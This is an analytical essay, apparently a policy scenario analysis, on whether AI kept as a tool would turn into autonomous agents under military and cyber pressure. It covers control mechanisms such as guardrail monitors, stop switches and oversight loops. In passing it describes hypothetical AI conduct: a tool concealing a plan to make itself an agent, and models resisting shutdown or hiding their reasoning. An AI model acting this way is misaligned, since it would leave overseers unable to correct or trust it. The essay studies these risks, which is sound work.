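# Can tool-style AI stay non-agentic under national security pressure? A scenario analysis

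## Tools, agents and human control

Tool AI answers, predicts or recommends, and leaves decisions and actions to people. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions itself. Some researchers propose that even very capable AI should remain a tool, because they think a system that takes no actions has fewer ways to do harm. Governments can accept this limit fairly easily when security threats are low, but it is much less clear that they would keep to it during a war, after a cyberattack on the power grid, or when a rival state is pulling ahead.

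Software that guards a national electricity company's computer network could take three forms. The simplest, the alert list, reads network traffic and prints a list of suspicious connections, worst first, and an analyst decides what to do. The approval blocker proposes cutting a particular connection and cuts it once the analyst clicks "yes". The hunter cuts the connection without approval, works out which password the intruder stole, looks for that password in use on other machines, locks accounts, takes servers offline, and continues until it finds nothing more.

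The alert list is tool AI and the hunter is an AI agent. The approval blocker is harder to classify because it acts, but only one step at a time and only with permission. Moving toward the hunter is attractive mostly because it saves time. A US Army captain said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

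### The 2012 exchange

The distinction became prominent through a dispute about a charity. The Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, was working on "Friendly AI", AI whose goals were so well chosen that people could safely let it act. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his objections was that it had neglected a safer option.

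Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route picks another. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would do best on some measure P, given the data D. A tool then displays A to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent executes A. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, so they can leave the execution out. He thought a very intelligent system built this way could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

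The institute's reply focused on the word "display". A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a much more capable system is asked why a certain DNA sequence would cure a cancer, doctors may have to accept its answer without being able to check it. Scoring the system on how people respond to its explanations does not help, because the system would then select its words for their effect on people. The institute also pointed out that a great deal of software, such as a car's stability control, already acts without asking. This was an early form of the argument that tools tend to become agents.

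Karnofsky's test of whether the software displays or executes is still the clearest one available, and it easily separates the alert list from the hunter. But he also assumed that a tool would show its reasoning and that its users would stay in charge. The institute's reply gives good reason to doubt that either follows just because the software doesn't act.

### Why the boundary is a scale

Most current agents consist of a language model and a fairly simple program around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt, turns the model's text into a command (open this page, run this code), returns the result to the model, and repeats. In the Georgetown University workshop report *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) took early agents of this kind as evidence that the gap between producing text and taking actions may be much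 smaller than people had assumed. A developer can use the same model in a tool that lists alerts and, a day later, in an agent that hunts for threats.

Toner and colleagues described agency as a matter of degree that depends on four properties: the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of the environment it can handle, how far it makes and adapts its own plans, and how directly it acts. A chatbot that advises a human hacker scores low on direct action because nothing happens until the hacker uses the advice. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion from one general instruction scores high on all four. Software that wins a staged hacking contest falls in between.

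*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth it also decides when to continue and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. The scale does not mark the level at which a system stops being a tool.

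Companies also disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of other software. A law or treaty that banned "agents" without defining them would therefore leave much room for legal dispute about which systems it covered.

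Even a tool at the bottom of the scale can influence what people decide. Suppose the electricity company's network produces 9,000 alerts a night and the alert list shows the top 20. The analyst makes every decision about those 20, but the ranking has in practice settled the other 8,980. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, makes this point about military software, arguing that ranking, framing and narrowing information already constrains a commander's independent judgment. This is a reason to examine tools closely, but it does not make the alert list an agent, because the intruder's connection stays open until a person closes it.

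### Autonomy, controllability and transparency

Autonomy, controllability and transparency are separate properties. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Controllability is how reliably the responsible people can direct, correct and stop a system, whether it is a tool or an agent. Transparency is how well people can see what a system did and why.

A system can be autonomous, controllable or transparent without being either of the other two. If the company installs a hunter on 4,000 machines, and each copy works alone, keeps no usable record and continues when headquarters loses contact with it, the hunter is autonomous but neither controllable nor transparent. An approval blocker built on a neural network that gives no reasons is only controllable. It does nothing until the analyst clicks, and she can retrain it or switch it off at any time, but nobody can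 explain why it proposes cutting the link to a particular substation. An alert list that a foreign supplier delivers inside sealed equipment, with every rule published and every rating recorded, is only transparent. The analysts can see which faulty rule puts a harmless backup server at the top each night, but they cannot change the rule, and they can remove the software only by replacing the equipment.

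"Controllable" and "non-agentic" are different properties. A hunter with narrow permissions, a full log and a stop switch that staff test every month is a controllable agent, while the sealed alert list is a tool that its owners do not control. A minister who demands "control over AI" might get it by banning the hunter or by paying for better ways to restrict and stop it, but only the ban would keep AI a tool.

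Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argued that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the system's capability. To show this, they kept the model, software tools and request the same and varied only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator plans the work and asks the system to do parts of it. A consultant comments on the system's plan and can pause its work, but may be unable to take over. They also distinguished autonomy from agency, which they defined as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For example, a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and very little agency.

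Mitchell and colleagues see a tighter connection, arguing that people give up control as a system becomes more autonomous, and that a system that writes and runs its own code beyond preset limits could override human control altogether. Autonomy and loss of control can still be distinct properties that tend to occur together, as height and weight do. Evidence from current practice favors Mitchell and colleagues. The software company Dataiku surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries, and only 10 percent said their organization could reliably identify and contain a problem agent within one to two hours, according to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). Dataiku sells software for AI projects and has a commercial interest in this concern, but even a figure several times higher would mean that organizations are adopting autonomous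 systems faster than the means to control them.

### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a loop, the process by which a system reaches and carries out a decision. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The approval blocker has a human in the loop. The hunter has a human on the loop if the analyst is at her desk with a stop button. Once she goes home, it runs the same code with no human in or on the loop.

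Both arrangements can leave the human without real control. If the approval blocker sends 300 requests an hour, the analyst has 12 seconds for each and will tend to approve them without checking them enough, a tendency known as automation bias. If the hunter takes a server offline in under a second, the person on the loop can reverse the action but has no real chance to prevent it. Human Rights Watch, in its 2012 work on robotic weapons, classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

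The phrases also don't specify what the person approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, in US military usage, a guided missile that steers itself still has a human in the loop if a person picked the target. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, suggested that it may be time to drop the loop language for autonomous weapons because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. The terms are too widespread to avoid, but a government's promise of a human in the loop means little unless the government specifies which action the person approves and how long that person has to decide.

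### Three outcomes

A state deciding how far to let AI act can end up in one of three positions. Under tools only, the electricity company runs the alert list and its staff do all the blocking. Under supervised agents, software takes actions with a human in or on the loop. This covers the hunter with an attentive analyst and also the approval blocker, a borderline case that counts because the software carries out the action. Under unsupervised agents, the hunter runs overnight and people read about its actions in the morning or not at all. One state may well hold different positions at once, such as tools only for nuclear launch decisions and unsupervised agents for filtering network traffic.

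The three outcomes are ordered by the AI's autonomy, not by its controllability or transparency. A state with only tool-style AI can still depend on software it cannot explain or correct.

Tool-only AI was once everyone's starting point. By 2026, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, according to *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). US defense personnel have used Google software to deploy more than half a million custom agents, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google. Some of these agents may do little more than answer questions. Many institutions would therefore now have to withdraw agents already in use to keep AI a tool.

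Some organizations do seem to retreat partially from autonomous agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that among organizations with autonomous agents, the share that let some software changes go live on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey. Those companies were also keeping their agents and putting them back under human supervision.

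### Security pressure and scenario analysis

National security pressure can come from a war, a rival's advance, an attack on infrastructure such as power or hospitals, or an accident with a state's own system. These do not all have the same effect on human control. War favors speed and machines that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. A rival's advance creates fear of falling behind. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior US defense officials have said the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development with the words "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". An accident with a state's own system pushes toward more control, at least for a while, and an attack on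 infrastructure could push toward either more control or less.

Scenario analysis is a way to think through such cases without predicting which will occur. The analyst fixes a starting situation, adds one pressure, and follows the plausible responses step by step. Suppose intruders black out a region for two days, and the inquiry finds that the approval blocker had flagged them 40 minutes before the analyst clicked. The government might stop requiring the click, which would give it the hunter. It might keep the click and hire more analysts. Or it might drop the click but require a stop switch and a complete log, which would increase both autonomy and control. Following each response shows what it depends on (here, whether the delay came from understaffing or the limits of human speed) and what an observer should watch for.

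The method cannot supply probabilities because the known cases are few and differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and the most relevant decisions are often secret. Past cases also involved less capable systems than those of late 2026, so the temptation to delegate was weaker. A collection of known cases will probably make restraint look rarer than it is, because a state that deploys an agent leaves contracts, announcements and sometimes wreckage, while a state that considers one and decides against it may leave no public trace.

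## Proposals to keep AI a tool

The main proposals since 2025 for keeping advanced AI a tool all allow some agentic systems. They differ on where to set the limit and who should enforce it. Those details matter under security pressure because a government that wants to get around a limit will start with its exceptions.

### Tools for the time being

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that promotes new technologies, published two scenarios of a world with advanced AI in 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts. One scenario is about decentralized, defensive technology, and the other is about Tool AI, which the institute's *AI Pathways* describes as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress "without replacing human judgment". The premise of the Tool AI scenario is that such systems could deliver many of the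 benefits people hope for from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.

The scenario prioritizes tools and limits agents without ruling them out, since its world avoids only "too much general or agentic intelligence". One of its economic ideas is a public fund that owns shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pays the profits to citizens. Robot fleets presumably act without a person approving each movement, so this future probably contains AI agents in the ordinary sense.

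According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this surprising, because only one of 39 people in the reader's own survey on the forum had voted to ban AI agents. The project team at the Foresight Institute replied that interviewees saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and that they might have reacted very differently if asked about locking it in forever. On this view, society could still develop AGI later, once it has adapted and is better prepared.

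An interim limit is easier for a government to accept because the government gives up less. But somebody has to decide when the limit ends, and a government that agreed to wait until society is ready may well decide after a blackout that it can't wait. Foresight's introductions to the scenario do not name an enforcer or discuss war. The 13 people who contributed to it come mostly from universities, AI companies and research nonprofits. None is listed under a defense ministry or an intelligence agency, though one works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Petrini and Erkers offered the scenarios, along with a set of forecasting questions, as starting points for criticism, and Foresight Institute staff said they were "not predictions or endorsements".

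### Closing the gate with chips and lawsuits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of Foresight's interviewees, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) redefines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre wants governments to enforce a ban on systems that have all three, which he calls closing the "gate".

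Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the three properties of autonomy, generality and high capability. The chapter "Engineering the future" in his essay *Keep the Future Human* gives as examples a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous only), a small language model (general only) and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players (highly capable, but only at Go). Systems that combine two of the properties would need "major efforts to manage". Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for any system that lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control.

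This is a much wider use of the term than Karnofsky's. The auction bot places its own bids, so it is an agent by the display-or-execute test. So is the electricity company's hunter, which would stay outside the gate as long as it was good only at defending networks. A drone that picks its own targets is autonomous and may be faster than any soldier, but it is also narrow, so the gate itself would not keep it out of an arsenal. Aguirre does list life-and-death decisions among those where automation may be inappropriate, and he wants existing law extended to cover them.

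Governments would enforce the gate mainly by limiting computing power. Companies would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run each model, and both amounts would be subject to hard caps. The training cap limits how capable a model can become, and the operating cap limits how fast it can work. Security features inside AI chips, similar to those in phones, would help enforce the law. Aguirre thinks inspectors could check compliance through the chipmakers, since there are only a handful of them.

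Liability would add financial pressure. A company that built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, paying for any harm the system caused even if the company had taken reasonable care. More limited and controllable systems would get an exemption, called a safe harbor. The most capable systems would also need safety guarantees before anyone developed them. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure with a reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. This would require the system to be controllable, which an agent could be. Such a proof also has limits in the field, because proving that software halts when it receives a stop command doesn't help if an enemy has jammed a drone's radio link.

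Aguirre argues that self-interest would lead a government to keep AI a tool. In his view, AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, so a race between the United States and China would only settle "which nation superintelligence gets first". He suggests that Washington replace the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI with an Apollo project for secure, trustworthy systems. The project would fund controls inside chips, methods of proving that an off-switch works, and the rewriting of vulnerable software.

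The argument should persuade officials who already doubt they could control AGI. Officials who think they could control it, or who expect a rival to build it anyway, would have much less reason to stop. Enforcement is also a problem because the government that polices the caps would be the customer with the strongest motive to exceed them, and it could order chips for itself without the locks. Lawsuits are a poor substitute, since courts in most countries are reluctant to hold an army liable for what it does in combat.

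Aguirre's Future of Life Institute has since emphasized control more than the absence of agents. In a 2026 essay series, Aguirre again argued for purpose-built tools, adding limits on access and guardrails outside the model, according to the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls human control non-negotiable but also holds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so a government could sign it and still run agents.

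### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research underlies today's neural networks, is trying to build a highly capable AI system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It would explain events and estimate probabilities. The paper describes three uses for it: helping scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers safely build still more intelligent AI. In the third use, the tool is again a step toward another system.

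*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that depends on how the system treats what people write. Suppose a foreign ministry announces that the troops on its border are there for an exercise. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. The proposed system's data would instead record that the ministry made this announcement on a certain date, and would treat "the troops are there for an exercise" as a separate statement that may be true or false. Only things like direct measurements, program runs and proofs would enter the data as facts.

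A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any such statement is. Given starting probabilities P₀ and a dataset Dₙ, probability theory fixes a single probability for statement y in context x, the Bayesian posterior Pₙ(y | x). The Predictor's output, Q(y | x), approximates this posterior and should improve with more computing power. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "the units have brought blood supplies", and the Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over the results. An analyst could read those statements, which makes the system more transparent than one that returns only a number.

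The developers would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing replies learns to influence its users. The Predictor would get no such reward, so training would not lead it to favor one future over another. This rules out some practices that would naturally appeal to a security agency, such as keeping whichever version of the Predictor had led to the most successful operations. The agency could still add the results of past operations to the data for a later training run.

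Bengio and colleagues also proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible ones with about the same training score, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The case that both quantities are small rests on reasoning rather than measurement: serious harm would take many false answers that are consistent with each other, and nothing in the training rewards that consistency. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

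Some of the gaps are large. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm, and much of the rest depends on it. The Predictor might also hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal. The proof covers only a Predictor that becomes dangerous by itself, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out misuse by people. An honest Predictor could remain a tool and still tell a general which six substations to bomb to keep a city dark the longest, if its owners allowed the question.

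### The predictor as a guardrail

Bengio's team hoped to persuade researchers, companies and policymakers to prefer Scientist AI, and their proposal includes no legal bans. They also planned for the possibility that these groups would build powerful agents anyway. In that case, the Predictor would serve as a guardrail, and every action an agent proposed would have to pass its check.

The guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm with and without the action. Suppose the hunter wants to disconnect a controller at a substation that supplies a hospital. The Predictor puts the chance of a dangerous outage at 10 percent if the hunter does this and 1 percent if it doesn't. These are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, which differ by a factor of 11, and the natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.4. The guardrail blocks the action if this number is above a threshold, α, so it would block the disconnection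 if α were 2 and allow it if α were 3.

People choose the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it should reflect "our risk tolerances". A government's risk tolerance changes in wartime. It could change α from 2 to 3 in an afternoon without retraining or replacing anything, and the Predictor would remain as honest as before. The government would also decide which harms to count, and an army does not want a guardrail that blocks harm to the enemy.

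A hunter behind this guardrail is more controllable, but it is still an AI agent, and the software check does not replace human supervision. The agent is unsupervised unless a person is also watching it. The 2026 proof does not cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor, and LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

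LawZero's research page so far lists papers but no Scientist AI model. Besides the design papers, it includes an experiment in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect and locate disturbances that researchers had introduced into their internal activity. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, according to LawZero (2026).

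Most of the money comes from governments. Canada and Germany committed about 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada is giving 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros. The two countries had named LawZero's work as a possible joint project in February, when they formed an alliance to reduce "strategic technology dependencies", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

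So worry about depending on foreign technology, which is itself a kind of security pressure, has helped to fund a non-agentic system. This supports the tool approach but falls well short of a commitment to tools only. BetaKit's report mentions no promise by either government to limit its own agents, and it describes Scientist AI mainly as a system for monitoring other companies' agents. Bengio wants governments to go further and stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

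### Agents that accept shutdown

Microsoft released its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. The 37-page draft's "single overriding objective" is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI", according to WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reported that, under the draft, Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reported that they may not expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and that they must fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. Most of these rules would be pointless for a pure tool such as an alert list, which has no task to carry out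 and no way to resist being switched off.

The hunter could therefore comply without becoming any less autonomous, as long as it stopped when told to and gave up when its next step would break a rule. Scientist AI is meant to remove the danger by removing the goals, while Microsoft's draft allows a system to pursue goals and aims to make it obedient.

Only Microsoft would enforce its draft code of conduct, and only for its own models. In September it was not yet training them on the draft, and it planned to publish a revised version toward the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The draft also forbids models from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Its absolute constraints outrank the customer's own policies, so on paper even a defense ministry could not lift them.

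An agent that sometimes fails on purpose is a nuisance in an office, but a commander whose air defenses deliberately fail during an attack will ask for another version or another supplier. The draft assumes that such customers will accept a refusal, or that Microsoft can afford to lose them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, objected to relying on companies in this way after the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses. The institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) calls on lawmakers to write the limits into law.

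### The defense gap

A law might not cover the army either. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and the best-known general law on AI, exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes under Article 2(3). The exemption follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The Act would cover the hunter on the electricity company's network, whatever duties it then imposed, but not the same hunter on a defense ministry's network.

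The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" that uses the system, so in an emergency a government could declare the defense of the power grid a matter of national security and argue that the exemption now covers the electricity company's hunter too. A court might reject the argument, since the company also has ordinary commercial reasons to protect its network, but the ruling could come long after the emergency.

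The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be controllable, meaning that people can oversee and interrupt them, but it does not restrict AI to tools. A future law that did restrict civilian AI to tools would probably exempt military use, as the AI Act does. Hospitals, banks and power companies would then use tools while the army ran agents, and the state would have the software and trained staff to spread agents to civilian networks in a crisis.

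Of the mechanisms proposed so far, Aguirre's locks inside chips have the best chance of binding an army, because they would work on any buyer who received standard chips. Proposals written specifically for military AI tend to recommend other measures. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends independent review, audit logs and risk-based approval rules for uses including military decision support and cyber operations, but an army could adopt all of these and still run agents.

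## Why rivalry between states may turn tools into agents

An army that the law exempts will keep to tools only as long as its leaders think tools serve it best. Two writers on AI have given reasons to doubt that this belief would last. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued that agents would outperform tools. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a good enough tool would recommend its own conversion into an agent. Both arguments are stronger when a state has a rival, though neither man was writing mainly about governments.

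### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining step comes to dominate the total time. Suppose the electricity company's approval blocker needs two seconds to find an intruder, and the analyst needs 58 seconds to read the request and click. Making the software instant would save two of the 60 seconds, while removing the analyst would save 58. As the software gets faster, the analyst accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the reward for removing the analyst grows.

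People can also become weaker than the programs they work with. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill needed to correct it.

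But Amdahl's law also implies that approval adds little delay when the rest of the decision is slow. A ministry deciding which electrical transformers to stockpile might spend 90 days on the analysis and one day waiting for the minister's signature. An agent that placed the order itself would save about 1 percent of the time. A lot of government work is like this, including budgets, treaty drafts and long-range intelligence estimates. The speed argument is strong when the whole decision takes seconds or minutes, as in missile defense or a fight between drones, and unfortunately these are some of the decisions that matter most in a war.

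Agents also have accidents, and the speed that makes them attractive makes the accidents harder to stop. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. High-frequency traders can't put many people in the loop without slowing down, so people have trouble finding a fault before the losses mount. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of someone hacking a whole drone fleet could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

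### Learning by acting

Gwern's less obvious claim is that agents will also be better at thinking. A system that learns from a fixed set of data sees many routine cases and few informative ones. A system that can choose its actions can ask for the examples it is least sure about, spend longer on hard questions, look things up and run experiments. For instance, a collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, but an arm that tries a movement, keeps what nearly worked and tries again will learn to grip. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became better than any human by playing against itself.

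Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer. This assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and an agent that causes accidents has not learned this.

Many of the actions on Gwern's list also take place inside the computer. A program that decides to spend another minute on a question still only displays an answer. AlphaGo played its practice games against itself, and the finished program could recommend moves to a person, which would make it a tool by Karnofsky's test. So the argument gives good reason to think that the best tools will come from training that rewards well-chosen actions, but much less reason to let those tools act in the world. Scientist AI is a bet that such rewards aren't needed even in training. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, also on Gwern's reading list, that narrow tools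 would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

This line between learning and use may not hold in training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. Even if that is only partly right, a government that uses such a model as a tool already has most of an agent, and its rivals know that it needs to add only the scaffolding.

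### When the best advice is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources that person controls. A good plan uses the most effective resources, and the AI is one of them. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without describing it that way, for example by copying the software into a system that acts, or by having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

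Armstrong thought the tool might even be motivated to conceal this part of the plan. That would require it to have preferences about what happens after it answers, and a tool may have none. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on such preferences. If the electricity company asks how to shorten the time intruders spend in its network, "let the software cut the connections" may just be the correct answer, and a human consultant might well give it too.

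One commenter objected that a tool told to do one thing and stop would stop. Another replied that it could suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan could still be to make it an agent. A narrow design gives better protection, since the alert list can only rank connections and cannot propose reorganizing the company. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to general planners, including today's language models. A person can still reject the plan, which is the purpose of keeping AI a tool.

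Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change is more worrying for a government because the company could end up with the hunter without anyone proposing it. The company might let the approval blocker act alone against a few known criminal addresses, then extend this to nights and weekends, and later let it lock accounts because intruders keep coming back with stolen passwords.

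For many tasks, a state would have no need to start using agents. If an intruder takes three days to get from a stolen password to a substation's controls, an analyst working from a tool's list of alerts has plenty of time to respond. But an intruder using an AI agent might take 20 minutes. Whether a tool is good enough therefore depends partly on what the other side is using.

### A game between two states

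A simple game with made-up numbers can illustrate this. Two states each choose between tools and agents without knowing the other's choice. If both choose tools, each scores zero. If only one chooses agents, it gains an advantage v₁ and its rival loses v₂. Each state also loses c to accidents if it uses agents, and e if its rival does, because the rival's accidents can cross borders. If both use agents, neither has an advantage, and each loses c + e.

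With v₁ = 2, v₂ = 6, c = 4 and e = 1, a state's scores are as follows:

| | Rival keeps to tools | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps to tools** | 0 | −v₂ − e = −7 |
| **State uses agents** | v₁ − c = −2 | −c − e = −5 |

Each state does better by matching its rival, because 0 is better than −2 if the rival keeps to tools, and −5 is better than −7 if the rival uses agents. So "all tools" and "all agents" are both stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Both are stable whenever v₁ < c < v₂. The states are much better off with "all tools", but they can get stuck in "all agents".

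What a state should do depends on p, the chance it gives to its rival going autonomous. The average gain from choosing agents over tools is

(1 − p)(v₁ − c) + p(v₂ − c)

which is positive when

p > (c − v₁) / (v₂ − v₁)

Here the threshold is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5, so a state should use agents if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to use them.

Suppose both states have a threshold of 0.5 and put p at 0.4, so both keep to tools. Then a cyberattack blacks out one state's capital, and its leaders decide that being left behind would be far worse than they had thought. Their v₂ rises from 6 to 10, which lowers their threshold to 2/8, or 0.25. They switch to autonomous systems, although they think no worse of their rival's intentions than before. The rival has not been attacked and its threshold is still 0.5, but it can see that the first state now uses agents, so its p rises to nearly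 1 and it switches too. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

An accident has the opposite effect. If one of a state's agents cuts off a hospital's power and the state's leaders raise c from 4 to 5, the threshold rises to 0.75. A state that estimated p at 0.6 and was about to deploy agents would now decide against it. If the accident were bad enough to push c above v₂, the state would keep using only tools even if it knew that its rival had agents.

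A state suffers the harm e whenever its rival uses agents, whatever the state itself chooses, so e doesn't affect its choice and isn't in the formula. If e were 100 instead of 1, the threshold would still be 0.5, and two states that both used agents would each score −104. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model of a race to AGI, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision. A government can therefore sincerely warn about the dangers of everyone's agents while building its own.

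Making agents easier to control also makes states more willing to use them. Suppose engineers give the agents narrower permissions, complete logs and a reliable stop switch, and c falls from 4 to 3. The threshold drops to 0.25, as it did after the cyberattack. Each agent is safer, but two states that switch from tools to agents as a result go from 0 to −4 (if e stays at 1). A minister who funds research on off-switches to restrain AI may be making supervised agents more likely and a tools-only policy less likely. The research could still be worth funding if the state was going to deploy agents anyway.

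### When restraint needs enforcement

Restraint is less likely to hold when v₁ is above c. If v₁ is 5 and the other numbers are as in the table, a state whose rival holds back scores 1 by using autonomous agents and 0 by holding back too. If its rival uses agents, the state scores −5 by using them and −7 by holding back. Agents are therefore the better choice whatever its rival does, and the formula gives a threshold of −1, which every possible p exceeds. Both states will end up at −5, although both would score 0 if neither used agents. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would gain by abandoning its own.

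Enforcement can help. If other countries imposed sanctions worth 1.5 on any state that used agents, the effective downside of autonomy would rise to 5.5 and the threshold would return to 0.5. But they would first have to detect the agents, which is hard because agents are software. Even then, sanctions would make restraint possible again without guaranteeing it, since "all agents" would also remain stable.

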